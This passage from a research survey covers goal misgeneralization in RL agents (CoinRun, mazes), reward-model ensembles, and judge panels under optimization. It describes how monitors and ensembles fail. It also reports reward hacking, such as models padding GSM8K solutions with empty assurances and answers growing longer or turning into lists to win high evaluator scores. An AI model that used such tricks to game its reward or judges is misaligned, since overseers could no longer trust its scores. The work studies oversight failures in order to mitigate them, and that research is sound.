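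When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents still ran to the end of the level. Each agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic still gave the highest value to positions beside the wall, but the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned "move right" and the critic "get to the wall". Comparing the two would therefore reveal an inconsistency at the wall, but probably not when the agent ran past the coin.

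A different training setup led to the same proxy goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm and a network with memory, which the first agents lacked. Their agents also ran to the end. Averaged over ten seeds, they earned almost the same reward when the researchers made the coin invisible, so they were collecting coins only by bumping into them on the way. In a similar control by Langosco and colleagues, the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that treated it as invisible would have, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

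### Levels that separate the two goals

The simplest remedy is to train on some levels where the coin is not at the end. Langosco and colleagues varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. They counted how often the agent died or got stuck, and how often it reached the end without the coin, which is goal misgeneralization. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

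Shah, Varma and colleagues found that training coins didn't have to cover the whole level. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

A second game gave a less encouraging result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This may be because a corner-seeking agent loses very little reward when the cheese is close to the corner, so training barely penalizes the proxy.

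All these remedies require the designer to know which feature to vary. Shah, Varma and colleagues point out that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before deployment, because many features of the world never change during training.

### Agents that differ only in their seeds

The CoinRun agents behaved consistently across seeds, but a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that this consistency depends on the test. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the wrong rule if the designer wanted it to seek lines.

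Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this test in a smaller maze, where training an agent took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their seeds, which set both the initial weights and the training levels, and tested each agent on 1,000 levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. A few had no preference but still navigated the maze as well as before. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others the gem.

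Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to the agents receiving images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and the choice is arbitrary. An agent that uses the green channel has trouble detecting a red line, and vice versa. Among 100 further agents trained on plain black backgrounds, about as many preferred a red line to a green one as preferred green to red.

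A monitor that compared such agents would therefore detect frequent disagreement in choices between the green line and the gem, but much less in choices between the red line and the gem, where most of the agents made the same mistake. The 100 BERT models similarly disagreed about swapped subjects and objects but not about passives.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If such exceptions appear once in 512 runs, an ensemble of ten has a 1.9% chance of including one. Their study is similar to an ensemble experiment because they measured each agent's preferences, but they did not test whether disagreement among agents could serve as a warning.

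### Asking for help when uncertain

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent's own uncertainty reveals that it has the wrong goal. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the end. To stand in for a human supervisor, they trained an expert on levels with randomly placed coins. In testing, the first agent could ask for help at any step, and the expert would then choose the action. Trinh and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 test levels with randomly placed coins.

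The first five methods used the probabilities that the agent gives to its possible actions, or the raw scores (logits) from which it computes them. The agent asked for help when one of these measures crossed a threshold:

- the probability of the most likely action was low
- the highest raw score was low
- the probability of the action it actually chose was low
- the raw score of that action was low
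- the entropy of all the probabilities was high

Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour on training levels. With a threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest probability, for example, the agent asked for help on about 20% of the test steps. Varying the threshold let them compare methods at the same rate of asking for help, which matters because any method does better if the expert takes over more often.

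All five methods performed about equally well and beat the agent without help, even when the agent using them asked for help very rarely. But the agent usually asked at the far right wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have become uncertain only when it reached the place where the level had always ended and nothing happened. In a riskier task, asking after the mistake would be too late.

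They therefore tried an anomaly detector on the agent's observations instead. The detector, Deep SVDD, is a network that learns to map familiar inputs near a central point and treats inputs that land far from it as unusual. Trinh and colleagues gave it either the raw image or the agent's internal features, the values in the second-to-last layer of the agent's network. The detector clearly did better than the five action-based methods when given internal features, but only barely better when given raw images. They suggest that the coin is too small a part of the image for a change in its position to stand out.

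An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than the five action-based methods and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests help because many of them come early in the level, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. If so, much of the improvement from asking came from the expert's skill, and the gain over the unaided agent is not evidence that the agent had detected a problem.

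To find out how much better a method could do, the researchers trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. This would rarely be possible in practice, since it requires rewards from the conditions in which the agent will be used. Both helpers far outperformed every other method, and even the expert playing alone. They differed in what they could observe:

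| Input to the helper | Asked for help when a coin was present | Asked for help when no coin was present |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper given the raw image learned to call the expert when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The helper given the agent's features called the expert near ledges, where a good jump was useful whether or not a coin was nearby. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all, because the agent did not need to detect it during training.

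The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. A helper trained to maximize reward might ignore a faint trace of the coin if asking near ledges earned more reward, and Langosco and colleagues' control does not rule out such a trace. But the comparison does show that information available in the image was missing from the agent's learned features, or at least much harder to use there.

### An inference about ensembles

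Shah, Varma and colleagues suggest preventing goal misgeneralization by representing all the functions that do well on the training data, for example with an ensemble, and deferring to a human whenever the functions disagree. They warn that requiring unanimity may make the system too cautious, and that averaging over the functions instead may make it depend heavily on the starting probabilities it gives them.

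Trinh and colleagues studied one agent, so applying their results to an ensemble is an inference. If ten agents have all learned to run right and ignore the coin, they will tend to choose the same actions as they pass it, and moving the coin will not make them disagree. They may still disagree at ledges, near monsters or at the far wall, but a monitor that tracks disagreement would then raise alarms in much the same places as the single agent did, for reasons that have little to do with the coin.

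Confident agents can still disagree if some jump for the coin and others run on. The inference therefore depends on how often a new seed produces an agent that seeks the coin. Few if any of the ten agents in Shah, Varma and colleagues' experiment can have sought the coin, since their average reward was nearly the same when it was invisible. Training many CoinRun agents and recording where they disagree could test the inference directly.

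### Learning when to yield to an expert

Later work treats asking for help as a separate skill. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which a separate policy decides at each step whether an expert or a trained agent, called the novice, should act. The novice does not interact with the expert during training. Each step the expert takes incurs a penalty, and the benchmark averages results over a range of penalty sizes. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including games and simulated robot tasks.

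No method was the best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability was among the strongest. Measures of the novice's confidence did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments. Helpers trained directly on the test conditions did better in 15 environments when they were given the raw observations in addition to the novice's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to do a task by itself does not acquire easily usable information about its own uncertainty. This inference fits the result with the two CoinRun helpers.

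However, the benchmark is a weaker test of wrong goals. Its version of CoinRun makes the test levels harder but does not move the coin, so the novice may lack skill, but pursuing its goal still leads it to the coin. Danesh and colleagues also had no access to the test levels when they set the thresholds, so they simulated the test on training levels, using an undertrained copy of the novice as the novice and the novice itself as the expert. The undertrained copy fails because it is less competent, so a threshold that suits its failures may not suit an agent that is competent and confident but has the wrong goal. None of the methods they describe compares separately trained agents.

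### Two candidate rewards and a human choice

Lee and colleagues and Daniels and colleagues trained classifiers to disagree on unlabelled inputs, then used outside information to choose between them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to rewards in *CoinRun*, using an earlier version of ACE. They learned two functions that estimate when the agent has earned its reward, rather than two agents.

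The agent first trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly by moving right, and recorded the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A human could then provide one bit of outside information by looking at a typical high-scoring image for each function and choosing the one that showed the intended goal.

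The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function's estimates as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" agent that maximized the average of the two functions, without a human choosing between them. They tested all the agents on 50,000 other levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy that always moves right | 55.50% |
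| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without the human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE with the human choice | 71.70% |

In the first row, a policy that ignores the coin still gets it in more than half the levels, so the standard agent's 59% does not mean that it was looking for coins. The gain from ACE is larger. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a level in which the standard agent keeps jumping against the right wall while the ACE agent turns back for the coin.

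The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the success rate does not distinguish accidental misses from those caused by an imperfect reward function. The test covers a single game, and the results come from ACE's own developers. The test also favoured the method, because the exploration levels often separated the two goals. But the experiment shows that the two goals can be told apart with one human choice as the only new reward information. A group of agents that all run right could not tell them apart.

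### Training on the levels with the highest regret

Another approach is to find the levels on which the agent is failing and train on more of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) first shows why ordinary training may need more than a few levels that separate the goals. Suppose that returns (the total rewards for a level) lie between 0 and 1, and that the two goals call for different behaviour on a share $\alpha$ of training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. In practice, training stops somewhat short of the best policy. If it can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the result may be the proxy-seeking agent.

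Their alternative uses regret, which is the difference between the best return possible on a level $\theta$ and the return of the current policy $\pi$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V$ is the expected return. The goal of minimax training is to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over mixes of levels. A policy that can see the layout could get the best possible return on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$ falls short of the best possible return by at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including one where the two goals always differ.

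Regret can detect a shared wrong rule because it compares the agent with the best achievable result rather than with other agents. If ten agents all go to the corner of a maze while the cheese lies elsewhere, their disagreement is zero, but each one's regret is close to the maximum.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in small mazes, where a simulated mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With a fixed mix of levels, the mouse kept pursuing the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of training levels. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with even fewer. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training succeeded at 1%. These figures and the 2% in CoinRun suggest that the share of such levels needed depends heavily on the task.

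The strongest regret-based method stored the levels with the highest regret, altered them slightly to create similar ones, and used an exact solver to calculate the best possible return. It largely avoided the proxy in all three games tested, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. Without a solver, the method has to estimate regret, which it did by subtracting the agent's current return on a level from its highest return so far. If every attempt has failed, this estimate is zero, the same as for an unsolvable level. In the third game, where the agent collected keys to open chests, high returns were rare on the levels that mattered, and the same method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

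Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that the approach also has two requirements. The designer must be able to train on levels that separate the goals, and the reward on those levels must be reliable, which makes it an external anchor. If no training level separates the goals, a method that only replays stored levels cannot find one. Altering levels can still help, but only if the alterations can move the cheese away from the corner.

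### Reading and predicting the goal

A designer may sometimes find the proxy by inspecting the agent directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests that a person can read. Its case study uses a small grid in which the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place. The tree showed that the agent had solved this one layout without learning to look for the goal, and the case study tested this on further levels with randomly placed goals and lava. Reading the policy can reveal the problem without a second agent or an unusual level, but a tree small enough to read is much simpler than the networks that play CoinRun from images.

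Researchers can also try to predict an agent's goal from its training recipe. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents from more than 100 training pipelines, many with several stages, with each agent tested on more than 250 environments unlike those in training. If such predictions become accurate, they could reveal a proxy goal that agents from every seed share.

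A common way to supervise agents built on language models is to score each intermediate step of their work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematical reasoning, where a supervisor can check each step separately, and does not show whether the method can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long series of actions. The CoinRun agent illustrates the difficulty, because each jump on its way to the far wall is competent and would look correct to a supervisor who judged the jumps one at a time.

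## Groups of reward models and judges under optimization

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the test inputs, so a shared error did harm only as often as those inputs triggered it. But optimizing a language model to score highly with a group of evaluators makes it more likely to write answers that the group overrates, including answers it would rarely have written before.

Suppose all the evaluators in a group greatly overrate the same one in every thousand of a model's answers. A single answer has a 0.1% chance of being one of these. If the model writes a hundred answers and returns the one with the highest average score, the chance that the hundred include an overrated answer is about 10%, and with a thousand answers it is 63%. An answer that only one evaluator overrates is less likely to win, because the other evaluators' scores pull its average down. Stronger optimization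 therefore makes the outcome depend more on errors that the evaluators share.

Many of the evaluators in this research are reward models, which are language models retrained to output a score. They are usually trained on pairs of answers to the same question, with a label showing which answer a person preferred. If a reward model gives the two answers scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, so a two-point lead corresponds to a probability of 88%. Other evaluators, called judges, are general-purpose language models asked to assess an answer.

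Two common ways to optimize against an evaluator are best-of-K selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-K selection, a model writes K answers to each question and returns the one with the highest score, and its weights don't change. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model's weights to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking, or overoptimization, when the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

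### Uncertainty in reward models

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among reward models reveals their errors before any optimization. They made several copies of one pretrained language model, gave each a new random final layer, and trained them on people's choices between pairs of summaries. To make the copies differ more, they trained each on a random half of the comparisons.

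Gleave and Irving found that labelling the comparisons on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most gave no significant benefit over labelling random ones after 4,096 labels. This method should improve a reward model faster if disagreement marks what the ensemble has yet to learn. To see why it didn't, they replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a reward model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the correct probability for every comparison. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which explains about 13% of the variation in error.

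The test would have missed any error the ensemble shared with the reward model that supplied the labels, because that error would have looked like a correct answer. Gleave and Irving studied only one task. They suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model, and they speculate that ensembles of thousands might do well enough.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

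Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this explanation by pretraining T5, a Google language model, from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The pretraining seed set the initial weights and, because no run read the whole collection of web text, also which sample a run read, so models with different pretraining seeds were trained on slightly different data.

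The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one only 40% of the time if their pretraining seeds differed and 57% of the time if only their fine-tuning seeds differed.

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared single reward models with ensembles of five. They used each to pick the best of 64 summaries and counted how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the original language model. The table gives these win rates for ensembles that averaged their members' scores.

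| Parameters per reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At every size, groups of models with different pretraining seeds improved on a single model by at least twice as much as groups with different fine-tuning seeds. Size mattered even more. One model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as five models with 770 million each, although the five have more in total. *RewardUQ* (2026), a later comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, also finds that model size and initialization matter most for performance.

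The ranking was similar under reinforcement learning, which optimizes more strongly against the evaluators. When the penalty was weak enough, the larger reward model's scores often fell while the scores used for training kept rising. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this most with single models, in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles, and with pretraining ensembles only when the members were the smallest size.

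The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. As a check, Eisenstein and colleagues also had PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen these preferences, compare the answers. The ensembles still did better than single models, but PaLM 2's verdicts revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model had.

### Reward hacks that survived the ensemble

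Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific ways reinforcement learning had changed the answers. They found five changes that an ensemble with different pretraining seeds did not prevent, because all its members scored the changed answers highly.

| Task | Change in the answers |
|---|---|
| Helpful replies to a user | About half became lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data |
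| Summaries of Reddit posts | They became about twice as long |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | The longest passage copied from the post also doubled |
| Factually accurate news summaries | They became much shorter |
| Factually accurate news summaries | Fewer of them included numbers |

In the summaries, training exaggerated people's slight preference in the data for longer summaries with more copying. The lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common among the answers that people chose and those they rejected. The reward models seem to have generalized to unfamiliar answers in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the answers far from the training examples, where ensembles are known to underestimate their uncertainty.

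Ensembles brought little improvement in factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that every reward model for this task rewarded saying less, since a short summary without numbers contains few claims that could be wrong. They identified these hacks by comparing the answers with the preference data rather than asking people to rate them, so some of the answers formatted as lists may have been real improvements.

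### Larger benefits with a simulated human

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Following an earlier design, they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters to stand in for people. It labelled the training comparisons for much smaller reward models and scored the final answers. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels at random, because people often disagree about which answer is better. Each ensemble had five members, fine-tuned with different seeds from the same pretrained starting point.

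They compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The last two are conservative because they lower an answer's score when the members disagree about it. In the hypothetical example below, the last column subtracts half the variance.

| Answer | Five scores | True quality | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
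|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Overrated by one member | 4, 4, 4, 4, 15 | 4 | 6.2 | 4 | −3.5 |
| Overrated by every member | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 4 | 8.0 | 7 | 7.8 |

Between the first two answers, the average picks the wrong one and both conservative rules pick the right one. If the third answer is also available, all three rules pick it.

In best-of-K selection with up to 12,500 answers, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization with either conservative rule, but averaging the reward models' scores led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed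 a penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the final score.

The two studies differ in what counts as the truth. Coste and colleagues treat the gold model's score as correct by definition. If the gold model and the small reward models all overrate long answers, a longer answer counts as an improvement, so the experiments cannot detect a hack that also works on the gold model. Reversing labels at random also adds errors that favour no particular feature, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from people, whose choices can be biased in consistent ways. The larger gains with noisy labels fit the view that ensembles are best at removing random errors.

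The training procedures also differed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate model to near convergence for each strength of the penalty. They point out that Coste and colleagues measured scores during training and so may have recorded models that could still have earned more reward at the same distance from the original model.

Later experiments with simulated or learned evaluators are open to the same objection about the truth. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers reached about the same gold score as three separate models. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that a single reward model merged from several specialized parts mostly beat ensembles of four models fine-tuned with different seeds, but their gold model was trained on the same preferences as the models it evaluated.

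Coste and colleagues also measured how much the reward models disagreed during reinforcement learning with noisy labels. Disagreement rose by about 2.5 times when training maximized the average score, but by only about 20% when it penalized variance. The penalty worked as intended, but it also made disagreement less useful as a warning sign. Training that penalizes disagreement favours answers on which the models agree, whether or not they are right, so disagreement would change little in either case.

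### A panel of different language models

The members of these ensembles shared an architecture and a source of training data. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried a more varied group in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, without using the correct answers. They asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" about each solution and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B evaluated its own solutions.

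At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the reward came from checking the answers. But when training continued far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to the evaluator's tendency to output "yes".

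They then replaced the single evaluator with a panel of the model itself and fixed versions of three models from other developers, Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average of the four logarithms. It rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy on GSM8K still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The model had learned stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

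Averaging logarithms should have made the panel fairly sensitive to a single objection. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average logarithm is −1.16. If all four give it 90%, the average is −0.11, a higher reward. A panel with one confident dissenter would therefore have discouraged the stock phrases, so the rising reward suggests that confident dissent became rare.

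Rentschler and Roberts also included the correct answer in the evaluator's instructions for a small share of the training problems. With answers for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training, and with answers for 1% it fell only slightly. Adding three evaluators, by contrast, had not prevented the collapse. The experiment covers one trained model and one kind of problem.

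### A limit on how much selection can overstate

Afrin and Shihab analyze mathematically how the damage grows with the number of answers searched. Suppose a panel scores K answers to one question and returns the one with the highest average score. Let $z_k$ be the error in answer $k$'s average score, with a mean of zero. The chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most the largest of these errors.

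The result requires the errors to be no more prone to extreme values than a normal distribution with variance $v$. In exact terms, the average of $e^{\lambda z_k}$ must be at most $e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$ for every number $\lambda$. Because the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all K exponentials, it follows for any positive $\lambda$ that

$$E[\max_k z_k] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} E[e^{\lambda z_k}] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

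The right-hand side is smallest when $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, which gives

$$E[\text{overstatement}] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

The true quality of the chosen answer also falls short of the best of the K answers by at most twice this amount, on average.

When evaluators' errors are normally distributed with equal variance, $v$ is one evaluator's error variance divided by the effective number of models. The table gives the limit on overstatement when each evaluator's error variance is 1.

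| Panel | K = 4 | K = 32 | K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 1.67 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Four, independent errors | 0.83 | 1.32 | 1.86 |
| Four, correlation 0.5 | 1.32 | 2.08 | 2.94 |
| Unlimited number, correlation 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.86 | 2.63 |

A panel of unlimited size with a correlation of 0.5 that chooses among 1,024 answers has the same limit as a single evaluator that chooses among 32. The limit grows reassuringly slowly, since squaring the number of answers raises it by only 41%.

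This reassurance depends on the condition about extreme values, and an engineer can't verify that condition by measuring the variance on ordinary answers. In the example at the start of this section, every evaluator overrates one answer in a thousand. Suppose each does so by 10 points and makes no other errors. The variance of the error is then only 0.1, which would limit the average overstatement to 1.2 points when choosing among a thousand answers. But the thousand include an overrated answer 63% of the time, and if it wins whenever it appears, the average overstatement is about 6.3 points. Chen raised a similar objection to estimates that assume a smooth source of shared error. Afrin and Shihab state that variance alone does not guarantee their condition. They extend the result to a search that reacts to earlier scores, provided that the condition holds throughout, but warn that it may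 fail when training changes the model that writes the answers.

### Best-of-K tests with real judges

Afrin and Shihab also tested panels of real reward models, which they call judges. In their first test, two small language models answered 200 questions, and judges from up to three model families scored the answers. A separate reward model stood in for true quality. Four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 answers per question, the panel of four overstated the chosen answer's quality by 0.80 for one language model and 0.69 for the other, compared with 1.19 and 1.27 for a single judge. The loss of quality relative to the best available answer shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The test compared only a few panels, so the improvement might reflect which judges they added as well as how many.

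A second test avoided this problem by trying every combination of five judges on GSM8K, where an exact check of the final number shows whether an answer is correct. On average, the full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). It also overestimated the quality of its chosen answers less than single judges did.

The small size of the test limits what it can show about how to combine the scores. The model that wrote the answers was weak, and only 3% of them were right. The published averages imply that 44 of the 120 test problems had at least one right answer among the 32. The judge that had done best on separate tuning problems picked a right answer on 9 of those problems. Using the plain average of the five judges' scores did so on 12, and using the lowest of their scores did so on 13, only one more than the average.

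Afrin and Shihab also derived a version of their limit that an engineer can compute from data, without assuming normally distributed errors. It needs two external anchors whose errors are unrelated. With 80 problems to estimate the error, the computed limit was no tighter than the one already guaranteed by the range of the scores, and they calculate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs of answers. These experiments support the claim that several judges overstate less than a single judge does, but they can't establish how overstatement grows with K for larger models.

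### Pretraining diversity, worst-case scores and external anchors

Varying the pretraining seed is the best-supported way to make an ensemble's members differ. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summary task, it raised the win rate of the largest models by 4.7 points over a single model, compared with 2.0 for varying the fine-tuning seed. But it requires several pretraining runs, and all five hacks persisted. Rentschler and Roberts's panel was more varied, with models from four developers, but its reward also rose as accuracy fell. No study compared different seeds with different developers in one experiment, so it remains unclear how much it would help to vary the training data further.

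The evidence for taking the lowest score is mixed. Coste and colleagues found it valuable, especially with noisy labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than other rules overall, and slightly better than the average only in some comparisons with smaller reward models. A conservative rule is an easy safeguard against model-specific errors, but it helps little when the models share a wrong rule.

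External anchors are the only remedy here that acts directly on shared errors, and the GSM8K experiment shows that a few may help a lot. Stopping training early, which Rentschler and Roberts mention as another way to avoid the collapse, also relies on an anchor, because someone has to measure true accuracy to know when to stop.

It is hard to find anchors for tasks without an exact check. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as substitutes for an exact check. Their rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended questions, where the two models tended to prefer opposite answers. An exact check can also be uninformative. On a set of programming problems with automatic tests, none of the model's answers passed, so the tests could not distinguish a good choice by the judges from a bad one.

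## Surveys of released models

Rentschler and Roberts's panel used models from four developers, but the evaluators still came to accept the same empty phrases. One panel cannot show how typical this is. Other researchers have compared many more released models, which takes little computation because public leaderboards store each model's answers to the same questions.

### Hundreds of models on the same questions

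Kim and colleagues compared 349 language models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on HELM. If wrong answers were random, they would have matched 13% of the time on Hugging Face and 33% on HELM. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of the HELM pairs agreed more often than expected by chance.

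Some pairs of models were nearly copies of each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 both failed on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two models. An engineer who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, and could not have predicted this from the company names.

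Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to each dataset to find out which pairs of models agree most. One dataset contains résumé ratings from 20 models, and the table gives the correlation between those models' errors. The last row is the sum of the regression's three accuracy terms.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy with no shared company or architecture | 39.8% | 60.2% | 0.65 |
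| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not included | not included |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points | +0.09 |

On Hugging Face, a shared company and architecture together raised agreement by 14 points, nearly three times as much as the extra accuracy did. On HELM, accuracy had about six times the effect of a shared company. On Hugging Face, even two unrelated models of average accuracy agreed on 40% of the questions both got wrong, three times the chance rate. The regressions explain between 34% and 61% of the variation between pairs.

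### Mistakes and rising capability

The link between accuracy and shared errors also appears in the survey by Goel and colleagues, who measured it with CAPA. Their measure replaces the count of matching answers with the probability that two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

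Here $D$ is the set of questions, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$ of question $x$. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$, and every question has $k$ options, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{k-1}.$$

CAPA is then $(c^{p}_{\text{obs}} - c^{p}_{\text{exp}})/(1 - c^{p}_{\text{exp}})$, which has the same form as kappa. For the earlier pair of 90% accurate models with eight shared errors, kappa was 0.78 regardless of which wrong answers the models gave. On a ten-option test where both models are always certain, CAPA is 0.79 if they give the same wrong answer on all eight questions and 0.36 if they give different wrong answers on all eight.

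A rise in CAPA can reflect rising confidence as well as growing similarity. Even two identical copies of a model have a CAPA of zero if the model always gives the right option a probability of 70% and each of three wrong options 10%, because random draws from these probabilities match no more often than chance predicts. Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other similarity measures, so confidence is unlikely to explain all of their results.

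They took 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, which is evidence against difficulty as the main explanation. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem enough to restore diversity. Kim and colleagues' largest dataset comes from the same leaderboard, so the two surveys are not fully independent evidence for the trend.

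### Judges and weak supervisors

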